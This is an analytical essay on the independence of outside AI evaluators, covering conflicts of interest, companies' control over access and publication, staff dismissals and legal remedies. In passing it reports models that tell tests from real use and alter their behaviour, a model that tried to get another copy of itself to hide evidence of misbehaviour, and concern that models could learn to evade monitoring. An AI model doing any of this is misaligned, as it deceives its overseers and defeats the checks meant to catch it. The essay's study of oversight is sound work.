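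Section 2.2 therefore sets a condition the evaluator must meet, while section 2.4 concerns disclosure to readers. An evaluator can satisfy section 2.4 by disclosing an awkward tie, without ending it.

The AI Evaluator Forum's open letter *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (September 2026) states that an embedded evaluator's organisation should not accept any payment or other reward that depends on its findings. A company may still pay for the evaluation itself. Frontier AI companies should not own or govern the organisation, and it should have no other significant commercial business with them. Evaluators should mitigate potential conflicts of interest as well as disclose them. More than 100 people signed the letter, including the Nobel laureate Geoffrey Hinton and the heads of several evaluators, but it is not binding.

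METR also has a policy, which commits it to mitigating conflicts where possible and disclosing in its reports any that it can't mitigate. Bak-Coleman's first essay, *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation* (2026), quotes the policy on how METR decides which conflicts matter. METR writes down the full details of each staff member's potential conflicts and what that person contributed, then considers whether, if it published all of this, "a reasonable person not affiliated with METR" would have "materially less trust in the assessment".

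This test is broader than AEF-1's question about employment because it has no time limit and can cover a job offer, a friendship or a sister's shares. It also depends on the person's role, so a former OpenAI employee who maintained the computers would matter less than one who wrote the conclusions. Its weakness is that METR's staff have to guess what an outsider would think. People in a small field, where almost everyone has a former colleague at an AI company, may come to see such ties as normal and underestimate how they look to outsiders. The passage also covers only staff, not donors.

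### Bak-Coleman's critique

After Bak-Coleman's first essay appeared in November, some people involved with the Forum contacted him and pointed him to AEF-1, which did not reassure him. He writes that the document runs to about 19 pages, while the conflict policy of the International Committee of Medical Journal Editors takes about one, and that it ignores the large literature on conflicts of interest. The gaps he found are important, though length and references aren't important in themselves.

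#### Past and future jobs

AEF-1's employment question covers only simultaneous work, so it misses people who have just left a company, have recently consulted for it or are discussing a job there. Medical and scientific journals usually consider interests from the past several years. PNAS, for instance, treats an interest as relevant if it existed in the 48 months before submission. Bak-Coleman gives three examples of people whom a longer window or a question about job offers would have covered.

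The most serious case involves METR's assessment of Anthropic in November 2026. Anthropic had invited METR to review internal data and interview staff while preparing to list on the stock market, and METR concluded that the company was developing AI about twice as fast as a year earlier, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). Bak-Coleman reports that one of the evaluators was in talks with Anthropic about a job, and that METR still answered "No" to the question about simultaneous employment. His source is the disclosure section of METR's own report, so METR apparently told its readers about the talks. The answer was also correct, since job talks aren't employment, but the question was flawed because it covered only employment.

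It isn't clear whether the talks affected the findings, or which conclusion a job applicant would have thought Anthropic wanted, since faster progress might please investors and alarm regulators. Sam McCandlish, one of Anthropic's founders, said that METR had "complete independence" to form its conclusions and that many of them matched his own. That could be true of an accurate report or a slightly deferential one. He also acknowledged that Anthropic had redacted a lot, which makes METR's work harder to check. Readers therefore have to rely more on the people who did it, so a pending job matters more than it would if the report printed all its evidence.

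Bak-Coleman's other two examples concern past work:

- Luke Hewitt consulted for OpenAI on the risks of AI persuasion and appears as a contributor in OpenAI's safety report on its GPT-4o model. He later co-wrote a report by Transluce on how models behave towards people with mental health problems, which evaluated GPT-4o.
- Tom Cunningham left OpenAI for METR, which credits him for work on evaluations and infrastructure in its *Frontier Risk Report* of May 2026. That report covered OpenAI, but its AEF-1 checklist does not show his recent employment there.

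Hewitt's case seems more awkward, because he had worked on the safety of the model he later helped evaluate. Neither example is evidence of bias, but a line about each man's previous work would have been easy to add and would have let readers decide how much it mattered.

#### Competitors and relatives

Section 2.2 forbids control by the company under evaluation but doesn't expressly forbid control by its competitors. Bak-Coleman's example is Goodfire, which OpenAI announced as an embedded assessor in November 2026. Anthropic invested in Goodfire's $50 million funding round in April 2025. If Anthropic still holds the stake, section 2.4(3) would require Goodfire to disclose it, but section 2.2 would not disqualify Goodfire.

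Bak-Coleman acknowledges that the public announcements don't reveal whether Anthropic has any control over Goodfire. Participation in a funding round often buys a small minority stake with little power. The Forum's September letter had already narrowed the gap, because its ban on ownership and governance covers frontier AI companies in general, not just the one being evaluated. But the letter sets no threshold for a minority stake, so it's unclear whether Goodfire would meet its conditions. It would be sensible for Goodfire to publish the size of the stake and any rights that come with it.

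Bak-Coleman also thinks AEF-1 is too lenient about family, friends and colleagues. In his hypothetical example, a brother and sister start an AI company. The brother gives his shares to his sister, leaves, and starts an evaluation organisation that depends on their father's charity. The father has also invested in the company. While the brother is evaluating the company, his sister offers him a job at four times his salary. Bak-Coleman argues that none of the specific questions in AEF-1's checklist would catch any of this. The general duty to disclose relevant conflicts presumably would, if the brother took it seriously, but people often use checklists so that they don't have to rely on evaluators taking such duties seriously.

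#### Donors

Bak-Coleman's broadest objection is that billionaires who invest in AI companies also fund charities that fund evaluators, and that staff move between the companies, charities and evaluators. Page Hedley, for example, advised OpenAI on policy and ethics and ran the AI programme at a philanthropic organisation before he co-founded Guidelight, one of the groups Bak-Coleman discusses. Rajiv Dattani has been METR's chief operating officer, sits on its board and was a founding adviser to Transluce. Bak-Coleman wonders how people would feel if the companies were BP and Shell, and a charity funded by oil money paid for the inspectors.

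He expects the reply that some donors have moved their AI shares into charitable vehicles, which does remove their personal profit. But a charity that owns the shares and also funds evaluators has more money to give away when the AI company does well, so the evaluators still have a slight interest in the company's success.

The oil comparison is effective, but it proves less than it seems to. An oil company that funded its own inspectors would gain directly from lenient ones, whereas a donor with a small stake in one AI company who spends heavily on research into AI's dangers has mixed interests at most. If every indirect link counted, almost nobody would be independent, since anyone with an ordinary pension probably owns a little of Microsoft and Google. Bak-Coleman does have a good case for disclosure. He objects that AEF-1 lets an evaluator's donors keep large stakes in the company under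 evaluation undisclosed, and readers should be able to find out whether the main donor has one.

### A conflicted expert or an independent novice

The main argument against a strict ban on evaluators with ties to AI companies is that qualified evaluators are scarce. Many people who can recognise a gap in an AI company's training records learned to do so by working at one.

In the earlier example of opinion shopping, a single evaluator passed 10% of the unsound systems, and 10% of its passes were wrong. If a former employee's loyalty raises the share of unsound systems that pass to 20% and nothing else changes, about 18% of the passes are wrong. If an outsider with no ties but little experience misses more problems and passes 30% of the unsound systems, 25% of the passes are wrong. With these invented numbers, the public is better off with the conflicted expert than with the inexperienced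 outsider.

The numbers could easily be different, and nobody has measured them for AI. The calculation also leaves out the fact that if all the experts come from the same few companies, they will tend to be lenient about the same things, and a second expert won't correct the first. Novices at least make a variety of mistakes. This is a reason to put people with different backgrounds on the same evaluation. The Forum's letter recommends that companies embed several organisations and allow them to publish their disagreements.

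Medicine has better evidence on whether ties affect results. *Industry sponsorship and research outcome* (Lundh, Lexchin and colleagues, 2017), which Bak-Coleman cites, is a review for Cochrane, a network that assesses medical research. It pooled comparisons of manufacturer-sponsored drug and device studies with studies that had other sponsors. The manufacturers' studies were 1.27 times as likely to find that the product worked (95% confidence interval 1.19 to 1.37) and 1.34 times as likely to reach a favourable overall conclusion. If half of the other studies found that the product worked, a ratio of 1.27 would mean that about 64% of the manufacturers' studies did.

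The manufacturers' studies did about as well as the others on random allocation and follow-up, and somewhat better on blinding (keeping people from knowing who received which treatment). A reader who judged the studies only by these usual measures of technical quality would have missed the difference. Sponsors can get favourable results from a sound trial by, for example, comparing a new drug with a weak alternative. They may also sponsor trials of products that are more likely to work, which would produce some of the same pattern without any bias.

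The Cochrane review is about sponsors' money, and METR doesn't accept money from AI companies. Ahn, Woodbridge and colleagues (2017) studied personal ties in *Financial ties of principal investigators and randomized controlled trial outcomes*. In their sample of 195 drug trials, 76% of those with positive results had a lead investigator with financial ties to the drug's manufacturer, compared with 49% of those with negative results. The association remained after they adjusted for who funded the trial. It could still have an innocent explanation, since companies may seek out investigators who are good at spotting promising drugs.

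These studies give good reason to doubt that sound methods make ties harmless. The medical evidence mostly concerns money, so it doesn't settle how much a former job matters once someone no longer receives fees or holds shares. To run the same comparison for AI, researchers would need many more evaluations and consistent records of who had which ties.

### What to do about ties

Disclosure is the easiest remedy and would supply those records. But it may not reduce bias, because it leaves the tie in place and readers don't know how far to discount the result. It can even increase bias. *The Dirt on Coming Clean* (Cain, Loewenstein and Moore, 2005) describes an experiment in which people estimated the value of the coins in a jar with help from advisers who had seen it more closely. Some advisers earned more if the estimate was too high, and they exaggerated more when they had to disclose this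 than when they could keep it secret, perhaps because they felt they had given fair warning. The people they advised did not discount the advice enough to make up for it. Disclosure is clearly not a cure, although professional evaluators may behave better than these advisers because they have expert readers and reputations to protect.

It helps if someone other than the person disclosing a financial interest decides whether it is a conflict. Under RAND's *Financial Conflicts of Interest in Public Health Service-Funded Research* (2026), the office of the general counsel, RAND's chief lawyer, reviews researchers' financial interests, determines which are conflicts and draws up a plan to manage each one. The procedure applies only to research funded by the US Public Health Service, for which RAND has to follow federal rules. A small evaluator has no such office, but the Forum's members could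 share a reviewer, ideally one from outside the field.

Recusal means a person with a tie stays out of some or all of the work. According to Bak-Coleman, the American Heart Association and the American College of Cardiology let a panel member with a relevant tie join the discussion but not vote on the recommendations it affects. Both also treat ties to companies with competing products as relevant. An AI evaluator could similarly have a former employee of a company explain how its systems work while others score the tests and write the conclusions. This keeps most of the expertise, though it is harder in a small team. Only three people investigated OpenAI's agents after the Hugging Face attack, so recusing one would have removed a third of the team.

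A cooling-off period bars people from evaluating a company soon after leaving it, or from joining a company soon after evaluating it. PNAS's window of 48 months is suitable for disclosure but would be severe as a ban. In December 2026, it would exclude anyone who had worked at the company since December 2022, the month after ChatGPT's release, which would rule out nearly everyone with recent knowledge of its systems. Six months or a year seems more realistic for the people who lead an evaluation. Rules about later jobs are harder to enforce, particularly in California, where METR is based and the law voids most contracts that stop people from changing employers. An evaluator can still require its staff to report any job talks at once and step away from the project until the talks end. That rule would have dealt with the case at Anthropic with little disruption.

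Divestment, or selling the shares, removes a financial interest. METR's founder, Beth Barnes, sold all her OpenAI equity to limit real or perceived conflicts with METR's work. But staff often can't sell shares in a private company when they want to. A rule against holding shares would also cost the most for people who joined a successful company early, who may be among the best qualified. Those who can't sell should at least not lead an evaluation of the company, since it would be odd to put someone in charge while their savings depend on its share price.

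Adan and colleagues treat independence as a matter of degree, and distinguish an evaluator's freedom to judge and publish from its ability to run tests and keep operating over time. They count a philanthropic grant as under the evaluator's control while the grant lasts, but free credits from a model's provider as only partly so. By that measure, METR's donations make it more independent of the AI companies, but its free use of their models makes it less so. Bak-Coleman would want the assessment to show what the donors own as well.

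A graded description of independence is more informative than a yes or no, but it could let an evaluator with serious ties present itself as "largely independent". Some ties should therefore disqualify an evaluator even if they are fully disclosed. These seem to include control by the auditee or a competitor, pay that depends on the findings, and a current job or job negotiations at the auditee. Past jobs, minority stakes and donors' investments are better handled case by case.

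Public authorities, rather than evaluators, may eventually draw this line. In the European Commission's *Call for participants* (2026), the AI Office invited experts to give their views at a workshop on the independence and qualifications that outside evaluators need under the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI. It has since published a report on the workshop, *Requirements for qualified independent external evaluators of General-Purpose AI models*.

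## Access that the company can refuse or withdraw

Even an evaluator with no financial or personal ties to an AI company needs its permission to look inside its models. Anyone can send questions to a released model and study the answers, which evaluators call black-box testing. Apollo Research's *The Need for Deeper, White-Box Access* (2026) explains why this reveals less than it used to. Apollo looks for behaviour such as deception, and newer models can increasingly distinguish tests from ordinary use and change their behaviour accordingly, so a clean result may mean only that the model detected the test.

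METR encountered a related problem when it evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026. OpenAI had reported attempts by the model to have another copy of itself conceal evidence of misbehaviour. METR (2026) wrote that it might become more worried if future models showed much less misbehaviour, because they could have learned to hide it from OpenAI's monitoring. METR thinks a conventional test before release can't rule this out, because doing so requires deep access to the company's internal systems.

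Evaluators of the leading American companies mostly get such access by agreement. The Tom's Guide article *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* pointed out in October that the companies keep considerable control over what outsiders see, which risks they investigate and what reaches the public.

### Why an honest evaluator might hold back

The company's main advantage in these negotiations is that it can refuse access, or grant it but limit the topics, the number of days, the staff whom evaluators may meet and the text they may publish. When METR and Redwood Research investigated the attack on Hugging Face, OpenAI at first gave them only two days on site, then invited them back twice, for a total of six days, Mother Jones reported. They had so much material that they delegated much of the analysis to AI agents, whose judgement they considered significantly worse than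 a human researcher's. They could presumably have checked more of the material themselves with more time, but only OpenAI could grant that time.

Evaluators who want to be invited back have a reason to soften their reports, even if they care only about protecting the public. Suppose an evaluator has found one serious problem at a company and expects to find four more like it if it stays another year. It can describe the problem bluntly, or in mild terms that few readers will notice. If the blunt version raises the chance that the company ends the arrangement by 30 percentage points, the evaluator loses an average of 0.3 × 4 = 1.2 future discoveries to make one discovery clear. An evaluator that makes this calculation will choose the mild version in order to protect the public. The same reasoning can apply every year, so it may never publish a blunt report.

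These numbers are invented, and the calculation leaves out two possibilities. The company might quietly fix a problem it hears about in private, which would make the mild report less harmful. Readers might also notice the pattern and stop trusting mild reports.

The company also has something to lose, because an evaluator that walks out and explains why can embarrass it, especially soon after a scandal. A report from METR will also reassure people more than one from an unknown firm. And METR doesn't always soften its findings. In its November report on Anthropic, it compared the company's public risk report with a private version and other internal data, and concluded that the public one "overall understates the level of acceleration", according to Boston 25 News' *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (2026). The timing was inconvenient for Anthropic, which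 was close to its stock market listing. But outsiders see only the criticisms that evaluators publish, so they can't tell how many were toned down.

Evaluators negotiate each arrangement separately, so the terms vary, even for the same evaluator:

- After METR evaluated GPT-5 in 2025, its staff member Lucas Sato could list in public what METR had redacted, including some longer extracts from the model's reasoning. He said that none of it affected the conclusions.
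- When it reviewed Anthropic's report on the risk of sabotage by its models, METR (2025) asked the company to complete a checklist confirming the assumptions on which its assessment would rest. At the time it couldn't publish the answers.
- In February and March 2026 Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI all gave METR access to their most capable internal models for the exercise behind METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026). Each company received a private report and could decide which non-public evidence appeared in the public one, but METR said that none of them had editorial control.

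A reader who trusts METR's reports in general is therefore relying on somewhat different rights each time.

### The July pilot and the September pledges

From 21 July to 11 August, OpenAI tried a closer arrangement with METR and Redwood, which each sent one researcher to review OpenAI's system for monitoring AI agents. Reuters reported the terms in October. The researchers could read internal code and documentation and speak to some technical staff. They had an escort on site and used OpenAI's devices, which "never left the premises". OpenAI received a 61-page report, while the public got a broad summary from which OpenAI could redact sensitive information. METR and Redwood could not independently disclose the redactions, though they said they expected greater transparency in future evaluations.

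The last of these terms matters most to readers. If evaluators can't mention a redaction, they may have to publish a summary that contains only true statements but omits the most important finding. The pilot was a trial, and OpenAI at least learned everything the researchers had found, but it would still be a poor model for evaluations meant to inform the public.

On 12 September Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called for AI developers to take in embedded evaluators and committed Anthropic to doing so. The same day, Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, promised that OpenAI would do the same and give evaluators "employee-like access".

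That phrase left a lot to negotiate, since a company's lawyers, salespeople and engineers can have access to different information. Later in September, Anthropic gave some details of its arrangement with Accenture. ITPro's *Anthropic moves fast on AI safety concerns with Accenture “embedded evaluator” partnership* reported that the evaluators would be able to watch models in training, follow decisions about building and releasing them, and speak directly to employees. Anthropic also said the exact details were "still being worked out".

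Both companies sought significant control over what outside reviewers could publish because they feared that the findings could reveal trade secrets, according to Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*.

### Three dismissals at OpenAI

Around the beginning of October, OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers: Mikita Balesni, Tomek Korbak and Jasmine Wang. Balesni and Korbak had helped investigate the Hugging Face attack, and Korbak was the technical point of contact for METR and Redwood.

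KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* gives the three researchers' accounts. Balesni wrote that OpenAI told him it no longer trusted him because he spoke too much to outside safety organisations, and he denied sharing the company's intellectual property. Korbak wrote that OpenAI told him it fired him over how he communicated with METR, but gave him no details and nothing in writing. OpenAI gave Wang a different reason, that she had accessed an executive's email. She replied that the company had given her access to the inbox for recruiting and that its IT department had failed to remove that access when she asked.

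OpenAI denied that it had punished anyone for raising safety concerns. In a statement that Financial Express printed in full, it said an investigation had found violations of "clear policies on handling sensitive information" and a breach of trust that went beyond what the researchers had described. It told NPR that all three researchers had violated policies more than once, and not only in their work with an outside evaluation group. OpenAI also said it was still committed to embedding outside assessors and was finalising contracts with them.

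Outsiders can't tell who is right, because OpenAI has not published the evidence from its investigation. The three researchers deny leaking to the press or dealing with outsiders beyond the scope of their jobs. Their open letter says that the company was developing its internal policies during the Hugging Face investigation, and that Balesni removed sensitive details from documents before he shared them. If so, the researchers may have thought they were following the rules, and OpenAI may have sincerely thought they had broken them.

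The effect on evaluation may be much the same whoever is right. An employee who hears that a colleague lost his job after dealing with METR, but doesn't know exactly what he did wrong, has a reason to tell METR less. The researchers wrote that their former colleagues had become afraid to speak and were unsure what they could still do. OpenAI could have reduced that fear without discussing anyone's case, by publishing clear rules on what employees may tell an evaluator.

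METR declined to comment on the dismissals. It was negotiating with OpenAI at the time, which gave it a reason not to offend the company, but it may also have known too little to say anything useful.

### Anthropic's terms with METR

On 15 October Anthropic announced that six METR employees had company hardware, office space and roughly the same access to internal systems as its own risk assessment teams. The METR employees can't see customer data, legally privileged information or details of the models' architecture. Anthropic also encouraged its staff to share information with METR as they would with colleagues working on the same risks, according to UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*.

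Anthropic can't veto METR's findings about its risks, incidents and practices. It can require redactions in narrowly defined categories, and METR can dispute a redaction publicly as long as it doesn't reveal the hidden text. A person familiar with the talks told Reuters that Anthropic had become more open as they went on. METR seems to have had some bargaining power, perhaps because Anthropic had made its promise in public.

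Anthropic is developing three levels of access for evaluators, and METR has the highest. At the first level, evaluators do narrow investigations and need Anthropic's approval to publish. At the second, they receive more information and can publish without approval, subject to redactions that they can challenge. At the third, they also get access like an employee's, with publication rights similar to those at the second level.

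SecureBio is at the first level. It is reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August risk report, and Anthropic has said it will consider giving SecureBio more access and better publication rights afterwards. Starting with a small project is reasonable, but SecureBio has to review Anthropic's work while Anthropic decides whether to move it up a level, and SecureBio can't publish a harsh review without Anthropic's consent. Anthropic could ease the pressure by publishing in advance what an evaluator has to do to move up.

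By mid-October, Anthropic had given one evaluator most of what it had promised. METR's November report on the speed of Anthropic's research came from a separate project. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish said in the statement published by ETV Bharat that this project began well before the pledge, so the report's usefulness and heavy redactions are not evidence of how the new terms work.

### OpenAI's four agreements

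OpenAI signed its own agreements on 16 November. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes the newsletter thezvi, quotes the companies' announcements at length, and the main terms are as follows:

- Apollo Research will have a team of six working within OpenAI for four months. It will assess whether models could covertly work against their developers, and whether OpenAI's safeguards would detect it. The team will see selected models, including unreleased ones and intermediate versions saved during training, along with training data, test results and records of flagged behaviour. It will publish two reports. OpenAI may ask it to redact confidential information, including evidence for its conclusions, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable.
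- METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, a form of training that rewards a model for success. Within that run it can set its own priorities and design its own experiments, using intermediate versions of the model, transcripts and monitoring records. A second assessment, of OpenAI's monitoring, depends on further agreement about its scope.
- Transluce has six weeks to examine the quality and coverage of the alignment tests that OpenAI runs on models late in their development. It will see selected models, the tests, their results and supporting documents. It can't publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally. The two organisations intend to follow this with about eight weeks of work in early 2027, when Transluce would also learn how test results affect decisions to release a model.
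- Goodfire will embed specialists in interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model. They will monitor training runs and help to correct unwanted behaviour. Their main audience is OpenAI's own researchers, although Goodfire will also publish what it learns.

Neither Mother Jones nor ITPro gives an end date for METR's or Goodfire's work. OpenAI said the assessors can publish their findings after it redacts confidential information, according to Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026).

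The four agreements cover different kinds of work. Mowshowitz thinks Goodfire's looks much like a contractor's job, which may well make OpenAI's models safer but won't give outsiders much basis for judging them. METR has a narrow subject and a lot of freedom within it. Transluce will check OpenAI's tests, which is useful because the company relies on them, but the public won't hear what Transluce finds about the internal models.

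Apollo's agreement is the most detailed. Infobae's *OpenAI incorporará investigadores externos para detectar si sus modelos de IA intentan* (2026) reported that access covers only the models, periods and questions that Apollo has agreed with OpenAI. OpenAI can withhold information because of security, intellectual property or technical difficulty, but it has agreed not to withhold data just because they are unfavourable. OpenAI also chooses which employees Apollo may speak to. If anyone else approaches the Apollo team, Apollo has to involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation.

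Apollo can't publish information from conversations with employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. Suppose an engineer mentions that a monitoring system was switched off for a week in May. If May lies outside the agreed period, Apollo may not get the logs it needs to check this, and would have to ask OpenAI to confirm it. If OpenAI refused, Apollo could report the refusal and how it limited the conclusions, but not what the engineer had said.

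This rule has a sensible purpose, since engineers can misremember things and publishing a rumour could do unfair damage. Apollo's right to report a refusal is also a clear improvement on the July pilot, when METR and Redwood couldn't independently disclose redactions. But OpenAI would decide both whether Apollo saw the logs and whether to confirm the engineer's story, so Apollo might have no other way to establish a fact it had good reason to believe.

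### Do the terms meet OpenAI's pledge?

Sydney Von Arx, who founded the safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that only two of the four assessors seemed able to talk to employees. None had access to Slack, which OpenAI's staff use to message one another. She thinks interviews matter because employees can tell evaluators what the evaluators are missing. Korbak said that embedded auditing works only if auditors get an employee's access "as opposed to being hired to do a specific job", and he accused OpenAI of quietly walking back Altman's promise. Balesni recalled that in his last week at the company, he watched outside auditors negotiate for small improvements in access and asked colleagues why they were negotiating when Altman had already promised it.

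Mowshowitz is glad the assessments are happening but points out that none of them checks whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices and commitments. This may be the most important omission, because an evaluator can answer a fixed technical question well without learning that the company skipped a step in its own procedures.

Lama Ahmad, OpenAI's frontier assurances lead, said that assessors would have deep access to some of the most sensitive tools and models the company's researchers use. Assessors can ask to speak to employees who aren't on the approved list, and they can ask the company for statements about things they have learned informally. OpenAI said that there are no standards yet for embedded evaluation, and that it expects to deepen its relationships with assessors over time.

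In its October proposal, which Mother Jones quoted, METR said that outside researchers should ideally see as much of the code and infrastructure as staff working on similar problems, including the training code and simulation tools. An OpenAI researcher who studies misbehaviour in models can presumably read Slack and ask a colleague a question without first checking a list. By that standard, the November agreements fall well short of Altman's promise, and OpenAI acknowledged in a footnote that METR's assessment is narrower than METR had proposed. What OpenAI offers next will show whether it has abandoned the promise or is approaching it slowly, and Transluce's second assessment would be an early sign.

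Companies have real reasons for caution. To judge a risk, an evaluator may need information that the company regards as crucial intellectual property. McCandlish defended the redactions in METR's November report partly on commercial grounds. He also argued that explaining what was speeding up Anthropic's research might give others "a roadmap" for going faster, which would worsen the risks METR worries about. He could be right, but it's awkward that a company with a commercial reason to keep information secret also decides whether disclosing it would be dangerous.

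Another worry, Reuters reported, is that embedded staff could take what they learn to a competitor. Someone who has spent six months studying how Anthropic trains its models would be an attractive recruit for OpenAI. Confidentiality agreements help, but staff will still remember what they learned, and a company may never find out that an idea has leaked.

Security is another reason to limit access. A small non-profit is an easier target for spies than a company with billions of dollars, and some evaluators have put a lot of work into protecting themselves. METR (2026) describes restricting logins to preapproved devices, controlling which programs can run on its computers, and preventing researchers from reading transcripts of models they aren't authorised to see. Accidents are also a risk. OpenAI (2026) disclosed in August that two outside testing partners had found incidents in which their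 test set-ups let models act beyond the intended boundaries. Such incidents are a good reason to supervise tests that evaluators run on their own systems, but a weaker reason to restrict someone who is reading documents on an OpenAI laptop in an OpenAI office.

Companies also argue that evaluations work better when both sides cooperate. OpenAI says it has supported independent tests of early versions of its models since GPT-4 and leaves outside laboratories free to apply their own methods. An evaluator who understands how a model was trained will waste less time, and engineers will explain more to someone they trust. But this cooperation needs open conversation, so it is hard to use it to justify a list of approved employees.

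The companies' case is strongest for limits on what evaluators may copy or publish. It is weaker for limits on what evaluators may look at, since secrets are much less likely to get out through people who have signed confidentiality agreements than through a public report. It is weakest for limits on whom evaluators may talk to, because a company could allow the conversations and still forbid evaluators to repeat any secrets.

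### Better terms

Standard contracts would save evaluators from negotiating every clause. The AI Evaluator Forum's September open letter proposed shared conditions, including rules on payment and ownership. Reuters reported that METR's October proposal included private interviews with staff, timely publication, and openness about redactions and limits on access. OpenAI was right in November that the field had no settled standard, but these two proposals were available to work from.

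A good contract would also protect the evaluator's access. In the earlier example, a blunt report raised the chance of losing access by 30 percentage points and reduced expected future discoveries by 1.2. If the company had to give a year's notice before ending access and publish its reasons, the increase might fall to 5 points, and the expected loss to 0.2 discoveries. The evaluator would then do more good by being blunt. A fixed publication date would also help, because the evaluator could no longer delay an awkward finding until after the next renewal.

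The Frontier Model Forum notes that its members and outside assessors differ in their aims and approaches to assessment, so one contract may not suit everybody. Still, a six-week review of test quality and a four-month search for sabotage could share the same clauses on redaction and termination. The larger difficulty is that a company can refuse to sign. Evaluators could agree never to accept less than the standard contract, but companies might then give access to evaluators who accept weaker terms instead.

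Defined levels of access, like Anthropic's, are easy to explain. Readers who know that SecureBio is at the first level and METR at the third know roughly how much to expect from each. If every company used the same levels, readers could also compare companies, and companies would have to say more than "deep access". But an evaluator with full access to a model's inner workings may have no access to the meetings where the company decides whether to release it, so the levels should cover people and records as well as software.

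Employees who talk to evaluators need their own protection from retaliation. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, protects certain safety staff who report a catastrophic risk to the state's attorney general, a federal authority or responsible people in their own company. That list does not include outside evaluators such as METR. A legislature could add accredited evaluators to it, and until then a company could promise in its contract with the evaluator not to punish staff for answering questions truthfully. The promise would need some exceptions so that the company could still dismiss someone who actually gives away its secrets, but the company would at least have to state those exceptions in advance.

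Only the law can take away a company's power to refuse. Under Article 92 of the EU's AI Act, the European Commission can evaluate a general-purpose model or appoint independent experts to do so. It can do this when it can't tell from the documents it has received whether the provider is obeying the law, or when it needs to investigate a systemic risk. It can demand access to the model, including its source code. Since August 2026, it has been able to fine a provider that refuses. The maximum fine is 3% of the provider's worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

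The Commission's power to insist on access changes the position of any expert it appoints, because the company can't punish a harsh report by declining to invite its author back. But METR and Apollo can't invoke this power themselves. It applies to models on the European market, and it is doubtful whether it covers models that a company uses only internally, where several of this year's incidents began. The Commission may prefer negotiation to a legal fight with a large American company. Even so, a company that knows the Commission could insist has a reason to offer better terms voluntarily.

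Safe harbours are promises or laws that protect people who test a system in good faith, including those the company didn't invite, from lawsuits and account bans. Researchers need both kinds of protection, since a company that promises not to sue can still end a project by closing an account. The EU's voluntary code of practice for general-purpose AI covers both. Companies that sign it promise not to retaliate against independent outside evaluators over their tests or publications, as long as the evaluators meet conditions such as not disrupting the service or misusing people's data. In the United States, the Justice Department told prosecutors in 2022 not to bring federal hacking charges over good-faith security research, but this doesn't stop a company from suing or closing an account.

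Researchers working under a safe harbour don't depend on being invited back, so they face little pressure to accommodate the company. But without an invitation they can usually test only the released model, from the outside. They could discover that a chatbot gives dangerous medical advice, but not that an unreleased model has learned to evade its monitors. Safe harbours are therefore a cheap and useful addition to embedded evaluation, but they can't replace it.

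### Resident inspectors

Anthropic compared its arrangement with METR to banking, where regulators place permanent inspectors inside the largest banks. Jacob Krell of the security company Suzu Labs thinks the comparison works against Anthropic. He said in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks* that large banks get whole teams of examiners, rotating staff and decades of established process. He argued that six people can't audit a frontier AI company and would spend most of their time keeping up with the documents. John Strand of Black Hills Information Security called the arrangement exactly the kind of oversight people had been asking for.

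Nuclear power is in some ways a closer comparison. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) stations resident inspectors at the country's nuclear power plants. Federal rules require each plant to give them office space and the same immediate, unfettered access as regular employees, subject to the usual security and radiation checks. Plant staff may not warn one another that an inspector has arrived unless the inspector asks them to. Federal law also forbids employers from punishing nuclear workers for taking safety concerns to the NRC.

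This is very close to what Altman promised, but the inspectors are public employees with legal authority. The plant doesn't choose them, can't remove them for writing a harsh report and can't limit whom they speak to. The NRC recovers most of its budget from fees on the companies it regulates, so the industry largely pays for its own inspection. This is less of a problem than when a company pays a private auditor, because a plant can't switch regulators.

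Public employment doesn't free inspectors from every pressure. In 2002 workers at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio, which had resident inspectors, discovered that leaking acid had eaten a deep cavity into the steel lid of the reactor vessel. The NRC's inspector general later found that the agency had let the plant postpone a shutdown for inspection, in large part to reduce the cost to its owner. The inspectors' right to be on site didn't ensure that they would notice the damage or that their agency would put safety before the owner's finances.

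AI also lacks some of what makes resident inspection work. A nuclear inspector can compare a plant with its licence and with detailed technical rules built up over decades, but an AI evaluator has few such rules and has to work out what to look for while the system changes. Governments would struggle to hire enough qualified people, since AI companies pay far more.

A public authority could guarantee access, choose the evaluators and protect anyone who talks to them, while organisations such as METR and Apollo supplied the expertise. The EU's power to appoint independent experts already allows a version of this. The experts would still need to satisfy the company's security rules, as nuclear inspectors do, but their access wouldn't depend on its goodwill.

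## Who decides what is tested and what counts as a pass

An evaluator can have neutral funding, full access and legal protection, and still answer a question that matters little to the people a system affects. Suppose a city asks an auditor whether a hiring tool rejects women more often than men. The auditor examines every record and correctly reports no difference. If the tool also rejects most applicants with a speech impairment, the audit does not help them, but employers can still advertise that an independent auditor checked the tool for bias.

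Before that audit began, somebody chose which harm to test (unequal rejection), which groups to compare (men and women, but not disabled people) and how large a difference would count as a failure. *AI auditing* (Birhane, Steed and colleagues, 2024) treats choosing the harms and choosing the standards as separate stages of an audit, both before performance is measured. Mistakes at these stages are hard to catch, because a second auditor who repeats the test to correct measurement errors will still use the same harms, groups and standards.

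### Which harms developers test

*Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?* (Reuel, Ghosh and colleagues, 2025) examined 186 reports that developers published with new models and 248 later sources, most of them by outsiders. It looked for evaluations of bias, sensitive content such as hate speech, unequal performance across groups, environmental impact, privacy, financial costs, and the working conditions of people who label data and moderate content. It scored each subject from 0 (no mention) to 3 (an evaluation described in enough detail to understand it).

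Developers' reports scored 0.77 on average, and outsiders' evaluations scored 2.64. Part of this gap is probably because Reuel and colleagues included developers' reports whether or not they covered social impacts, but searched specifically for outside evaluations that did. The scores also measure detail rather than quality, so a thorough account of a poor test could get a 3.

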